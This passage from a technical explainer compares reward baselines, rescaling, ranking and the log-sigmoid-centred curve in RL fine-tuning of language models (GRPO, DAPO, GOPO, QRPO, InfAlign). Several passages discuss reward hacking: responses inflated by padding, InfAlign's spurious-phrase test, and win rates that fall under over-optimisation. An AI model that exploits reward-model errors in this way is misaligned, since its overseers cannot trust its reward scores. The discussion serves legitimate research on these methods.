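The quantile baseline's factor is 0.99 at p = 1/8, falls to a low of 0.71 at p = 4/7, and rises to 0.96 at p = 7/8. The group mean's factor is 7/8 at every success rate. So the quantile gives somewhat less weight to prompts near the threshold, and somewhat more to very hard and very easy ones, than the group mean does. That could affect training on a mixture of prompts, but much less than the switch between successes and failures suggests.

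The entropy proof doesn't show that the choice of baseline makes a difference, because it uses the wrong update. It gives each response its own adjustable score, or logit, and changes that logit by η·π(y|x)·(r(x,y) − b). But raising one response's probability lowers all the others, so the expected policy gradient changes the logit by η·π(y|x)·(r(x,y) − p) for any b, where p is the policy's mean reward on the prompt. With this update, the entropy formula doesn't depend on b.

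To see the error, suppose a policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and all three are correct. With b = 0, the assumed update raises the most likely answer's logit most, so entropy falls. But the true expected gradient is zero, since no answer is better than another. Noise in individual updates can still change entropy, and a baseline affects that noise, but the proof covers only the average update.

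Clipping is a more promising explanation. DAPO takes several update steps on each batch of samples and ignores a token's contribution once its probability has moved too far in the direction of its advantage. In these experiments, a token's probability could rise by up to 28% in a successful response, or fall by up to 20% in a failed one, before its contribution was ignored. Reusing samples alone would not break the cancellation, because the loss reweights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Clipping removes some of those terms, so pushing successes up is no longer equivalent to pushing failures down.

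The experiments fit this explanation. With the mean baseline, raising the upper limit from 20% to 26% increased accuracy on AIME 2024 from 32.3% to 40.6%, so clipping affected these runs. Wu and colleagues also tested each half of their method separately. Ignoring failures on hard prompts accounted for nearly all of the benefit when the upper limit was 28%, but ignoring successes on easy prompts mattered more when it was 20%.

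That test also changes the step size. The version that drops only failures on hard prompts keeps both the success term and the failure term on easy prompts, at full weight. Each term has the same expected gradient, so easy prompts get twice the expected step they get in the full method. The other version doubles the step on hard prompts. The results therefore link the benefit to clipping, but they don't separate the effect of clipping from the effect of changing the balance between prompts.

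Dividing by response length can also keep the baseline from canceling out of the expected update. The original GRPO averages a response's token gradients over its number of tokens, which in effect divides its advantage by its length. The expected update then increases the average of (r − b)/length, so a higher positive b favors long answers more. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which makes this effect much weaker.

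### Medians for small groups

Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, uses the median for a different purpose, to make training work with only two or four responses per prompt. The policy samples one extra response, which makes the group odd-sized, and the method calculates

A_i = (r_i − median) / (MAD + ε),

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the rewards from their median, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The middle response has zero advantage, so the update can skip it and still use the original number of responses.

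Responses 3, 5 and 8 to prompt A in the earlier example scored 0.0, 0.6 and 2.2. Their mean is 0.93, so a mean baseline would give response 5 a negative advantage even though it scored above the mean of the full group of eight. The median is 0.6, which gives response 5 an advantage of zero. The distances from the median are 0.6, 0 and 1.6, so the MAD is 0.6, and dividing by it gives the other two responses advantages of −1.00 and 2.67.

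Kim calls the reversal a sign flip and argues that it explains much of the loss of accuracy in small groups. To measure it, Kim sampled 128 responses to each of 250 prompts and compared the sign of each advantage in small subsets with its sign in the full set. Flips were most common with two or four responses, and the median produced fewer flips than the mean. Kim also randomly reversed the signs of some advantages during training. Accuracy fell as more signs were reversed, by about 4% when 5% of them were wrong.

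Random sign reversals are more damaging than the flips caused by a noisy baseline because they can turn the best response's large positive advantage into a large negative one. An error in the baseline flips the sign only for responses that score between the estimated and true baselines, and their advantages are usually small. The error also shifts every advantage in the group by the same amount, and these shifts average out if the baseline doesn't depend on the response. The experiment shows that wrong signs can hurt training, but not that ordinary baseline error does comparable harm.

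Compared with GRPO, the median version gained 1.4 to 4.6 points of accuracy with two responses per prompt, 2.2 to 2.7 with four and 0.0 to 2.6 with eight, but training took 6% to 26% longer. The accuracy results were consistent across five combinations of model and dataset, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters tested on GSM8K (school-level math word problems) and MATH-500 (harder math problems).

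Kim also checked whether the extra response explained the gain. The control sampled the same additional response, kept the mean and standard deviation, and dropped the response with the smallest advantage. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K:

| Responses used in the update | GRPO | GRPO with an extra response | Median version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
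| 8 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 84.6 |

An extra response alone clearly isn't enough. The first row is less certain than it looks, because the main results list the same 83.5% run with four sampled responses instead of three. The control also doesn't separate the effect of the median from that of the MAD, which replaced the standard deviation at the same time. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the spread, is a better test if its median version didn't either. With Dr. GRPO, the same model gained 6.2 points from the median with two responses and 2.7 with eight. Kim also reports gains from a combined reward for accuracy and format, but the caption labels those figures as placeholders, so they can't count as evidence.

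Tied rewards can make the MAD zero. The accuracy reward for MATH-500 is either 0 or 2. In an odd-sized group, one of these values has a majority and is therefore the median. More than half of the distances from the median are then zero, so the MAD is zero. A minority answer's advantage becomes 2/ε or −2/ε, or ±20,000 if ε were 0.0001. The size of the update then depends on ε and any other limit on the gradient, and every majority answer, not just one middle response, has zero advantage. An additional reward for formatting makes such ties less common but doesn't rule them out.

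### A median that comes from limiting each step

*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the median from a limit on how far each response's probability can move in one step, rather than introducing it to reduce noise. The goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping every response's new probability between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its old one, where ε is the size of the limit (for example, 0.2).

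The best strategy is to raise the probability of the better responses and lower that of the worse ones as far as the limits allow. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so if the limits are equal, the responses that go up must have the same total probability under the old policy as those that go down. The dividing line is therefore the median reward under the old policy. If the limits are unequal, with the ratio of new to old probability kept between c_l and c_h, the dividing line is the (c_h − 1)/(c_h − c_l) quantile. DAPO's limits of 0.8 and 1.28 would give 0.28/0.48, or about the 58th percentile.

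This quantile determines the target of each step, so the cancellation proof for a fixed baseline doesn't apply to it. Moving the quantile changes which responses should become more likely. The target depends on whether a response falls above or below the quantile, and hardly at all on how far.

Rewards of 0 and 1 usually don't split the answers evenly. If one answer in eight is correct and ε is 0.2, the best permitted step raises the probability of correct answers by 20% and lowers that of wrong ones by only 2.9%. Ao and colleagues' theory handles such cases with a smoothed median that keeps the total probability at 1. Their language-model version approximates it with the ordinary group median, which would be 0 here. Wrong answers then have a target ratio of exactly 1, so the target probabilities add up to slightly more than 1.

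The evidence for the median itself is weak. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the new method kept improving with more passes over the data and looser limits, while GRPO became unstable, but the two methods also used different loss functions. In a simulated humanoid-walking task with ten seeds, replacing the median with the mean gave comparable performance. This is unsurprising, because the switch changes whether an action counts as better or worse than the baseline only if the action's value lies between the mean and the median.

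### What changes with a learned reward model

A learned reward model gives continuous scores, so the update no longer switches between successes and failures. For the eight scores on prompt A, the 0.4-quantile is 0.2. Four responses have positive advantages, three have negative ones, and the one at the quantile has zero advantage.

A high quantile makes more of the advantages negative. Under the same definition, the 85th percentile of these scores is 1.5, slightly above the interpolated value of 1.47. Only response 8 then has a positive advantage, and six responses have negative ones. The average squared advantage rises from 0.93 with the mean to 1.93. But if the baseline is a fixed 1.5, the expected gradient is the same as with the mean, so subtracting the 85th percentile doesn't train the policy to target the top 15% of responses. The choice of quantile can change the target when the quantile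 is used as the centre of a curve.

A median taken from the same small group as the response changes the expected update. In a group of three, a response is its own baseline, and gets zero advantage, when one of the other two scores higher and one lower. If a share F of the policy's responses score below it, this happens with probability 2F(1 − F). The expected advantage therefore rises with the score at a rate of 1 − 2F(1 − F), which is 0.5 in the middle of the distribution and about 0.9 at the 95th percentile. With the group mean, the rate is always 2/3. So the median gives less weight than the mean to differences among typical responses and more to differences among extreme ones. Taking the median of only the other responses would remove this bias.

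The extra weight on extremes matters when the reward model makes mistakes, such as the inflated score for padding in response 8. In the group of three above, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives that response an advantage of 1.36. Using the median and the MAD instead gives it 2.67, because they are robust to the outlier and so don't shrink its advantage. Kim acknowledges that the experiments covered only rewards from answer checkers and that the benefit may not extend to learned reward models.

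## What changes when scores are rescaled or turned into ranks?

Unlike subtracting a baseline, rescaling a prompt's scores or replacing them with ranks changes the policy that training moves toward. Both make scores more comparable across prompts, but they also discard information about how much higher the reward model scores one response than another.

### Dividing by a prompt's spread

Let s(x) be a fixed measure of how widely the scores for prompt x vary, such as their standard deviation. As with PPO's running standard deviation, dividing the reward by s(x) has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by s(x):

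π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/(β·s(x))).

Prompts with a narrow spread therefore get a weaker KL penalty, and prompts with a wide spread get a stronger one.

If a prompt's scores under the starting policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the KL divergence at the optimum is s²/(2β²). Dividing the scores by s changes this to 1/(2β²). With β = 0.5, two prompts with standard deviations of 0.2 and 2 have KL divergences of 0.08 and 8 without the division, and both have a KL divergence of 2 with it.

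| | Spread 0.2 | Spread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people prefer a response one standard deviation ahead | 55% | 88% |
| KL coefficient after division | 0.1 | 1 |
| Relative gain in probability from that lead, before division | 1.5 times | 55 times |
| Relative gain in probability from that lead, after division | 7.4 times | 7.4 times |
| KL divergence at the optimum, before division | 0.08 | 8 |
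| KL divergence at the optimum, after division | 2 | 2 |

The division makes the policy move equally far on both prompts. Without it, the policy barely moves on the narrow prompt, where the reward model gives responses similar scores.

If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on both prompts, they account for all of the variance on the narrow prompt but only 1% on the wide one. The responses to the narrow prompt are then all equally good, but the divided reward still makes a response whose score was raised by error 7.4 times more likely relative to an average one, so the policy moves away from its starting point without improving on that prompt.

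Centring the scores doesn't change the preferences that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but dividing them by their spread does, because a one-point lead in that model always means a 73% chance of winning. If the scores fit the model, a narrow spread means that people would hardly care which response they got, and dividing by the spread hides this.

In practice, the training data may determine the scale of the scores poorly. The loss on a comparison, −log σ(Δ), keeps falling as the preferred response's lead Δ grows, so the reward model can keep increasing Δ unless similar comparisons have conflicting labels or training stops. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Absolute to Relative* that this drives scores apart and makes their size unstable. Dividing by the spread is easier to justify when differences in scale between prompts come from this effect.

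### GRPO's standard deviation

GRPO calculates the spread from the group that the current policy has just sampled:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

With only two responses, the better one always gets +1 and the other −1, whether their scores differ by 0.01 points or by 10. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also shows that dividing by the standard deviation can change where training settles. In an experiment with a bonus for diverse answers, the division moved the predicted end point by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the predictions for groups of four and eight. Each response's reward in that experiment depended on the other responses in its group, unlike with an ordinary reward model.

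*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known objection to dividing by the standard deviation and introduces Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this step. When a program marks answers as right or wrong, very easy and very hard questions have the smallest standard deviations, so dividing by them gives those questions extra weight. The paper calls this a question-level difficulty bias.

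The extra weight is relative to the true gradient of the success rate. GRPO's update is √(p(1 − p)) times a contrast between correct and wrong answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this holds exactly for each sampled group if p is the share of correct answers in that group. Without the division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is p(1 − p).

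In a group of eight, GRPO's multiplier is 0.33 with one correct answer and 0.50 with four, while Dr. GRPO's multipliers are 0.11 and 0.25. Both methods give the lopsided group a smaller step than the evenly split one, but the relative difference is smaller under GRPO.

As groups get larger, GRPO's objective for a question with success rate p approaches 2·arcsin √p instead of p. Its slope, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is 4.6 at a success rate of 5% and 2 at 50%, so the harder question gets 2.3 times the weight. Bay and Yearick calculate that groups of eight produce 54% of the large-group gradient at a 5% success rate and 93% at 50%, which reduces the ratio to about 1.3. The harder question loses more because most of its groups contain no correct answer and so contribute no gradient.

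This bias may not be harmful. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, the division raises the share of the gradient from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled.

Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance and produced shorter wrong answers. But Dr. GRPO removes GRPO's division by response length as well as its division by the standard deviation, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation. The experiments had no KL penalty. Without one, dividing by the standard deviation only changes how training balances questions that compete for the same model parameters, and the best policy for a single question stays the same.

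With a learned reward model, a narrow spread may just mean that the responses are nearly identical. Dividing by a small standard deviation is then more likely to produce a normal-sized update based on negligible differences than the unstable gradients that the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns it can cause. After division, the average squared advantage is always 1, and no advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7, or about 2.65. Dividing every prompt's scores by one standard deviation for the whole batch avoids magnifying these negligible differences, since it changes β by the same factor for every prompt.

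### Calibrated reward

Ranking goes further than division. The calibrated reward is the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that a response outscores, with ties counting as half. In Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, the definition is equivalent to

C(x,y) = P(r(x,z) < r(x,y)) + ½·P(r(x,z) = r(x,y)), where z ∼ π0(·|x).

If scores are continuous, ties have zero probability, and C(x,y) is the cumulative distribution function of the starting policy's scores, evaluated at r(x,y). For every prompt, the calibrated rewards of the starting policy's responses are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To see why, take any u between 0 and 1 and let q be the score that a fraction u of the starting policy's scores fall below. A response from the starting policy has a calibrated reward of at most u exactly when it scores at most q, which happens with probability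 u.

Calibration removes both offset and scale, because replacing r(x,y) with a(x) + c(x)·r(x,y), where c(x) is positive, doesn't change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. Applying any other strictly increasing function to a prompt's scores also preserves their order, so calibration removes differences in the shape of the score distribution too.

If the eight scores on prompt A from the earlier example are the reference sample, a new response that scores 1.0 beats six of them and gets 0.75. Its counterpart on prompt B scores 4.0 and also gets 0.75. On prompt A, responses that score 2.3 and 23 both get 1.

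A policy's average calibrated reward is its win rate against the starting policy, as scored by the reward model. Training on it therefore maximises the chance of outscoring the starting policy instead of the average score. But every win counts in full, even when the score difference implies only a 51% chance that people would prefer the winning response. Calibrated rewards run from 0 to 1 on the narrow prompt just as they do on the wide one, so calibration amplifies noise on the narrow prompt in the same way as division.

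### Calibrate, then transform

InfAlign is a method for language models that will be used with a known selection procedure after training. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. The method has three steps:

1. Sample K responses per prompt from the starting policy, score them, and use them to estimate calibrated rewards. The experiments used K = 100.
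2. Apply an increasing function Φ, chosen for the selection procedure, to each calibrated reward.
3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the transformed reward.

Calibration lets us choose Φ without training a language model. Because calibrated rewards are uniform under the reference policy, the optimal policy's calibrated rewards have density e^(Φ(u)/β) / ∫₀¹ e^(Φ(t)/β) dt for every prompt and every reward model. We can then compute the win rate and the KL divergence from this density by numerical integration.

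For best-of-N, the ideal Φ has slope

Φ′(u) = N² · F(u)^(N−1) · u^(N−1),

where F(u) is the share of the trained policy's responses with a calibrated reward of at most u. F depends on Φ, so Balashankar and colleagues solve for both by repeated substitution. Before training, F(u) = u, and the slope for N = 4 is 16u⁶. This is 0.25 at the median and 8.5 at the 90th percentile. Best-of-4 discards three responses out of four, so improving a median response rarely affects the output, while improving a good one often does.

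The simple function e^(10u) works almost as well as the ideal one for best-of-4, and e^(5u) does for best-of-2. For safety, the worst response matters rather than the best, because an attacker may sample many responses and keep the worst one. Against an attacker with four tries, −e^(−10u) is nearly ideal because it is steepest where u is lowest.

The experiments used PaLM-2 S models for the policy and the reward model. The judge, a larger PaLM-2 M model, agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. At similar KL divergence, InfAlign beat the best existing method by up to 3% in best-of-4 win rate on helpfulness and up to 8% on Reddit summaries, and by up to 5% in worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness. The paper attributes the harmlessness result to calibration with each prompt's median reward, although the method it describes uses ranks among 100 responses.

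Calibration alone, with Φ(u) = u, is the better test of what ranking does. It gave a better trade-off between ordinary win rate and KL divergence than the other methods, including PPO with the raw reward, on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched them on summaries. Its ordinary win rate was similar to that of a version of GRPO that compared 100 responses per prompt, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from comparing responses to the same prompt. Calibration took about 29% of the total training time.

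Balashankar and colleagues also claim that calibration reduces reward hacking. To test this, they added a fixed phrase, such as "Sure" for helpfulness, to the preferred responses in the reward model's training data. In the test data, they added the phrase to the rejected responses instead, so a reward model that relied on it would choose wrongly. The calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than the uncalibrated ones.

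Exact calibration never reverses the reward model's ranking of two responses to the same prompt, so this improvement must come from something else, such as ties in the estimated ranks or differences in how the calibrated models were trained. The test also didn't involve training a language model against either reward, so it doesn't show whether calibration limits over-optimisation.

### A normalising constant that is known in advance

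A uniform reward also makes it practical to calculate Z(x), the term in the optimal policy that sums over every possible response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a reinforcement-learning loop, avoids this calculation because Z(x) cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, NeurIPS 2025) calculates Z(x) instead, so its method, QRPO, can train on single responses.

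With the calibrated reward u in place of r(x,y), the sum becomes an average over a uniform distribution:

Z = E[e^(u/β)] = ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

The normalizing constant is the same for every prompt. At β = 0.2, it is 0.2 × (148.4 − 1) = 29.5, so the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(5u)/29.5.

| Share of starting-policy responses outscored | Change in probability |
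|---|---|
| 0% | × 0.03 |
| 25% | × 0.12 |
| 50% | × 0.41 |
| 75% | × 1.44 |
| 100% | × 5.03 |

The best response becomes about 5 times as likely, however high its raw score. For small β, this maximum factor is close to 1/β. Responses gain probability only if they outscore at least 68% of the starting policy's responses. On every prompt, the optimal policy has a win rate of 81% and a KL divergence of 0.65. With raw scores, the same β can produce very different changes on different prompts, as in the example with spreads of 0.2 and 2.

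QRPO trains the model by minimising the squared error

(u − β·log Z − β·log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)))².

This gives each response its own target, and the responses can come from an existing dataset. Estimating Z from raw scores is impractical when β is small, because rare high scores dominate the average of e^(r/β). Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ samples. QRPO still has to estimate each response's rank from a finite sample, but the error in that estimate is much smaller.

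The QRPO paper compares the method with DPO, SimPO (a DPO variant that normalises by response length) and REBEL (which learns from differences between raw scores). Each method got the same search over settings, with 225 trained models. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark.

| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
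| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO did best on Llama and roughly tied with SimPO on Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the score is the share of tests a solution passes, QRPO reached 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL.

These results are stronger evidence for the method as a whole than for fine-grained ranks. The best chat models used only one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference, the estimated calibrated reward is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the reference, and 0 otherwise. QRPO and REBEL also differ in more than ranking, because REBEL learns from pairs and QRPO does not.

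Matrenok and colleagues found less length bias in QRPO than in DPO and SimPO, measured by the correlation between a response's length and how much training had raised its probability. REBEL, which doesn't use ranks, also showed less length bias, so the improvement probably comes from training on the scores of a reward model built to resist length bias, rather than only on which response scored higher.

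### Ranks within the current group

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), from Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, ranks the responses that the current policy has just sampled. It gives the best one an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly:

A_i = 2 − (ρ_i − 1) · 4/(G − 1),

where ρ_i is the response's rank, starting at 1 for the best. The table compares it with GRPO on prompt A, and then shows what would happen if response 8 scored 6 instead of 2.2.

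| Response | Score | GRPO | GOPO | GRPO, response 8 at 6 | GOPO, response 8 at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.55 | −2.00 | −0.97 | −2.00 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.93 | −1.43 | −0.68 | −1.43 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −0.52 | −0.86 | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.31 | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.86 | −0.04 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 1.43 | 0.26 | 1.43 |
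| 8 | 2.2 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.00 |

The outlier moves GRPO's advantages for the other seven responses closer together and turns those of responses 5 and 6 negative. GOPO's advantages don't change, which is useful if response 8's score of 6 is a mistake but loses information if the response is exceptional.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation, chat and instruction following, with eight responses per prompt. Most runs used a Skywork reward model, itself built on Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 compared the outputs on five criteria, and the majority decided the winner. These are GOPO's win rates against GRPO at the end of training, at three sampling temperatures (higher temperatures make outputs more varied):

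| Model | Summaries (0.1 / 0.5 / 0.9) | Chat (0.1 / 0.5 / 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 53% / 58% / 58% | 54% / 50% / 52% |
| 4B | 51% / 54% / 49% | 54% / 52% / 55% |
| 8B | 58% / 54% / 56% | 59% / 56% / 56% |

GOPO usually won, but not at every checkpoint. For example, its win rate on chat with the 8-billion-parameter model was between 46% and 50% after 50 steps. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half as many steps, and the judge rated the two models about equal at that point.

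GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's, which may explain much of this speed. Their mean square is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), or 1.71 for a group of eight, against 1 for GRPO. Choi and colleagues show that this makes the gradient noisier by the same ratio, and the KL divergence from the starting policy grows faster. On prompt A, the two methods' advantages have a correlation of 0.99, so GOPO acts almost like GRPO with every advantage multiplied by 1.3. Since the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, this scaling has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 1.3.

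The win rates compare the two methods after the same number of steps, by which point GOPO has usually moved further from the starting policy than GRPO. With a smaller β, GRPO might have caught up. A comparison at equal KL divergence, or a GRPO run with its advantages scaled up, would show how much of the gain comes from ranking.

GOPO also optimizes toward a different policy from QRPO, because it ranks each response against the current policy's responses instead of the starting policy's. Its expected advantage is 4F(y) − 2, where F(y) is the share of the current policy's responses that y outscores. As the policy improves, responses that used to rank near the top become average, and the ranks spread out again among the best ones.

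The difference at the optimum can be large. Suppose ranks run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.2, ignoring clipping. Training settles when log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) equals F(y)/0.2 plus a constant. The best response is then 0.2 × (e⁵ − 1), or 29.5, times as likely as under π0, compared with 5 times when the ranks stay fixed. The KL divergence rises only from 0.65 to 0.88, because most of the extra probability goes to a small fraction of responses at the very top. These responses' scores are also the most likely to contain a large positive error.

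### Relative rewards

Niu and colleagues use a similar idea in Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR). When no program can check the answers, the reward is (G − ρ_i)/(G − 1), which runs from 1 for the best response in the group to 0 for the worst. If GRPO then standardises these rewards, the advantages for a group of eight are GOPO's divided by 1.31, so ranking no longer makes the advantages larger. When a program can check the answers, RLRR adds a small bonus for rank to the correctness reward, so a group still provides a signal when its answers are all correct or all wrong.

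On WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, a Qwen3-1.7B model trained with GRPO on the Skywork reward model's scores got 72.9 points. Replacing the scores with ranks raised this to 73.6. With a second reward model, the same change raised the result from 73.1 to 74.7. These comparisons test ranking more directly than GOPO's do, but the gains are small, and the results don't show how much WritingBench results vary between training runs.

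A new reward model that reads several responses together and ranks them reached 81.3. This gain is much larger, but it comes mainly from a different source of judgements, not from converting scores to ranks.

### When is the size of a difference worth keeping?

Choi and colleagues argue for ranking on the grounds that reward models learn from comparisons and are therefore better at ordering responses than at measuring their quality. Comparisons don't determine the offset of the scores, but they do carry information about the size of differences. If annotators prefer the favoured response 95% of the time in one kind of comparison and 55% of the time in another, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the reward model towards gaps of 2.9 and 0.2 points. Ranking treats these two gaps the same whenever the responses in each pair are neighbours in the order.

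Held-out human comparisons can test whether the sizes of score gaps are reliable. If a response that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time on every kind of prompt, the sizes are informative, and centring keeps them. If one-point leads win 90% of the time on coding prompts but 55% on creative writing, the raw sizes are misleading. InfAlign plots scores against ranks for ten prompts and calls the reward model miscalibrated because the points don't lie on a straight line. But a correct reward model could also fail that test, since real differences in quality needn't be evenly spread, so the test doesn't show whether the sizes are reliable.

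A compromise between raw scores and ranks is to average the predicted preference σ(r(x,y) − r(x,z)) over responses z from the starting policy. Like the calibrated reward, this average does not depend on the offset and stays between 0 and 1. But a response one standard deviation above the mean gets about 0.55 on the narrow prompt and 0.78 on the wide one, whereas ranking gives it 0.84 on both. Weak preferences therefore stay weak, provided the reward model's scale is right.

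Neither ranking nor rescaling corrects scores that put responses in the wrong order. Ranking limits how much a single inflated score can distort the update, but if padding gives response 8 to prompt A the highest score, that response is still reinforced most strongly, as it is with centring.

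## Why does the reference matter once a curve is applied?

Subtracting a per-prompt reference from the raw reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged unless a curve is then applied to the result. A saturating curve flattens above a certain raw reward, which depends on the reference. Raising the reference by a point moves some responses off the flat part of the curve, which changes the optimal policy.

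### Deriving the LSC transformation

Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transformation from a different goal than a high average score. They want the distribution of responses that the starting policy would give if we kept only the good ones. Let G be 1 for a good response and 0 for any other. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is

π0(y | x, G = 1) ∝ π0(y|x) · P(G = 1 | x, y).

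An exponent controls how strongly the target favours good responses:

π_target(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · P(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/β).

Training on any reward u(x,y) with a KL penalty has the optimum π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·exp(u(x,y)/β). The two distributions match if exp(u/β) = P(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/β), and taking logarithms gives

u(x,y) = log P(G = 1 | x, y).

The remaining step is to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if a person would prefer it to a reference response, y_ref, for the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model puts the probability of that at σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)). Writing r_ref(x) for the reference response's score, we get

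u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)).

The harmlessness runs used variations on "I can't answer that" as reference responses. No canned reply is a good enough answer to a request for help, so the helpfulness runs used the estimated 85th percentile instead.

The exponent is the number of independent comparisons with the reference that a response must win to be kept. With β = 1, the target is what we'd get by sampling responses from π0, having a person compare each one with the reference, and keeping only the winners. With β = 0.5, a response has to win two comparisons, and with β = 0.1 it has to win ten. The helpfulness runs used coefficients from about 0.02 to 0.14, equivalent to requiring between 49 and 7 wins in a row.

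### How much a higher score is worth

The slope of the LSC transformation is the extra reward for a small increase in score:

d/dr log σ(r − r_ref) = 1 − σ(r − r_ref) = σ(r_ref − r).

The curve's slope is also the predicted chance that the reference would win the comparison. Far below the reference, the slope is close to 1, so the transformed reward rises almost point for point with the score. The slope is 0.5 at the reference and close to 0 far above it.

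Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that have a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. Their scores are log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 and log(0.999/0.001) = 6.91 points above the reference. With the raw reward and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the better response's relative probability by e^2.31, or about 10. With LSC, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or 1.01. If the reference is already a good answer, people would hardly notice the difference, and a reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

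The example understates both factors, because the experiments used coefficients well below 1. For helpfulness, the raw-reward runs had coefficients of about 0.09 to 0.29, and even the largest raises the factor of 10 to about 3,300. For LSC, the factor of 1.01 becomes 1.07 at its largest coefficient and 1.56 at its smallest.

LSC needs the smaller coefficients to reach the same KL divergence, because a response gains little more once its reward saturates. As a result, at the smallest coefficient used for each reward, LSC pushes about four times as hard as the raw reward on responses far below the reference, and less hard only on responses more than about 1.2 points above it.

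### Where the assumptions may fail

The derivation shows that LSC is the right reward if the goal is to get the starting policy's good responses. It doesn't show that this is the best goal, and a different goal leads to a different curve.

It also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, including the scale of the scores. The reference removes the offset C(x) but doesn't change the scale. Suppose the reward model's scores are twice as far apart as people's choices justify. A response with a true lead of one point then appears to lead by two, and the curve's slope there is 0.12 instead of 0.27, so training reduces the weight on improving that response too early.

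The reward model's scores are most doubtful when they are high. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the predicted preference, σ(r − r_ref), with the rate at which DeepSeek-V3, another language model, preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's. The two agreed at first, but the actual win rate fell once the predicted preference passed 0.8. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, where the LSC slope is still 0.2. In a case like that, the curve would still reward score gains that no longer reflect better responses.

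A further assumption is that each prompt has one fixed reference. If the reference is instead a random response, the probability that the scored response is good is the average of σ(r − r_ref) over the possible references. The matching reward is then the logarithm of that average, which generally differs from LSC centred on the references' mean score.

### Without a reference, the offset decides

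Without a reference, the curve becomes log σ(r(x,y)), which sets the reference to 0 on every prompt. This would be correct for a reward model trained on single responses that people marked good or bad, because its score would estimate the log-odds that a response is good. Pairwise comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the reward scale.

In the earlier example, the scores for prompts A and B differ only by an offset of 3. The last column sets the reference at each prompt's 85th percentile, which is 1.47 for A and 4.47 for B.

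| Response | Score on A | Score on B | Slope on A, no reference | Slope on B, no reference | Slope on both, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.33 |

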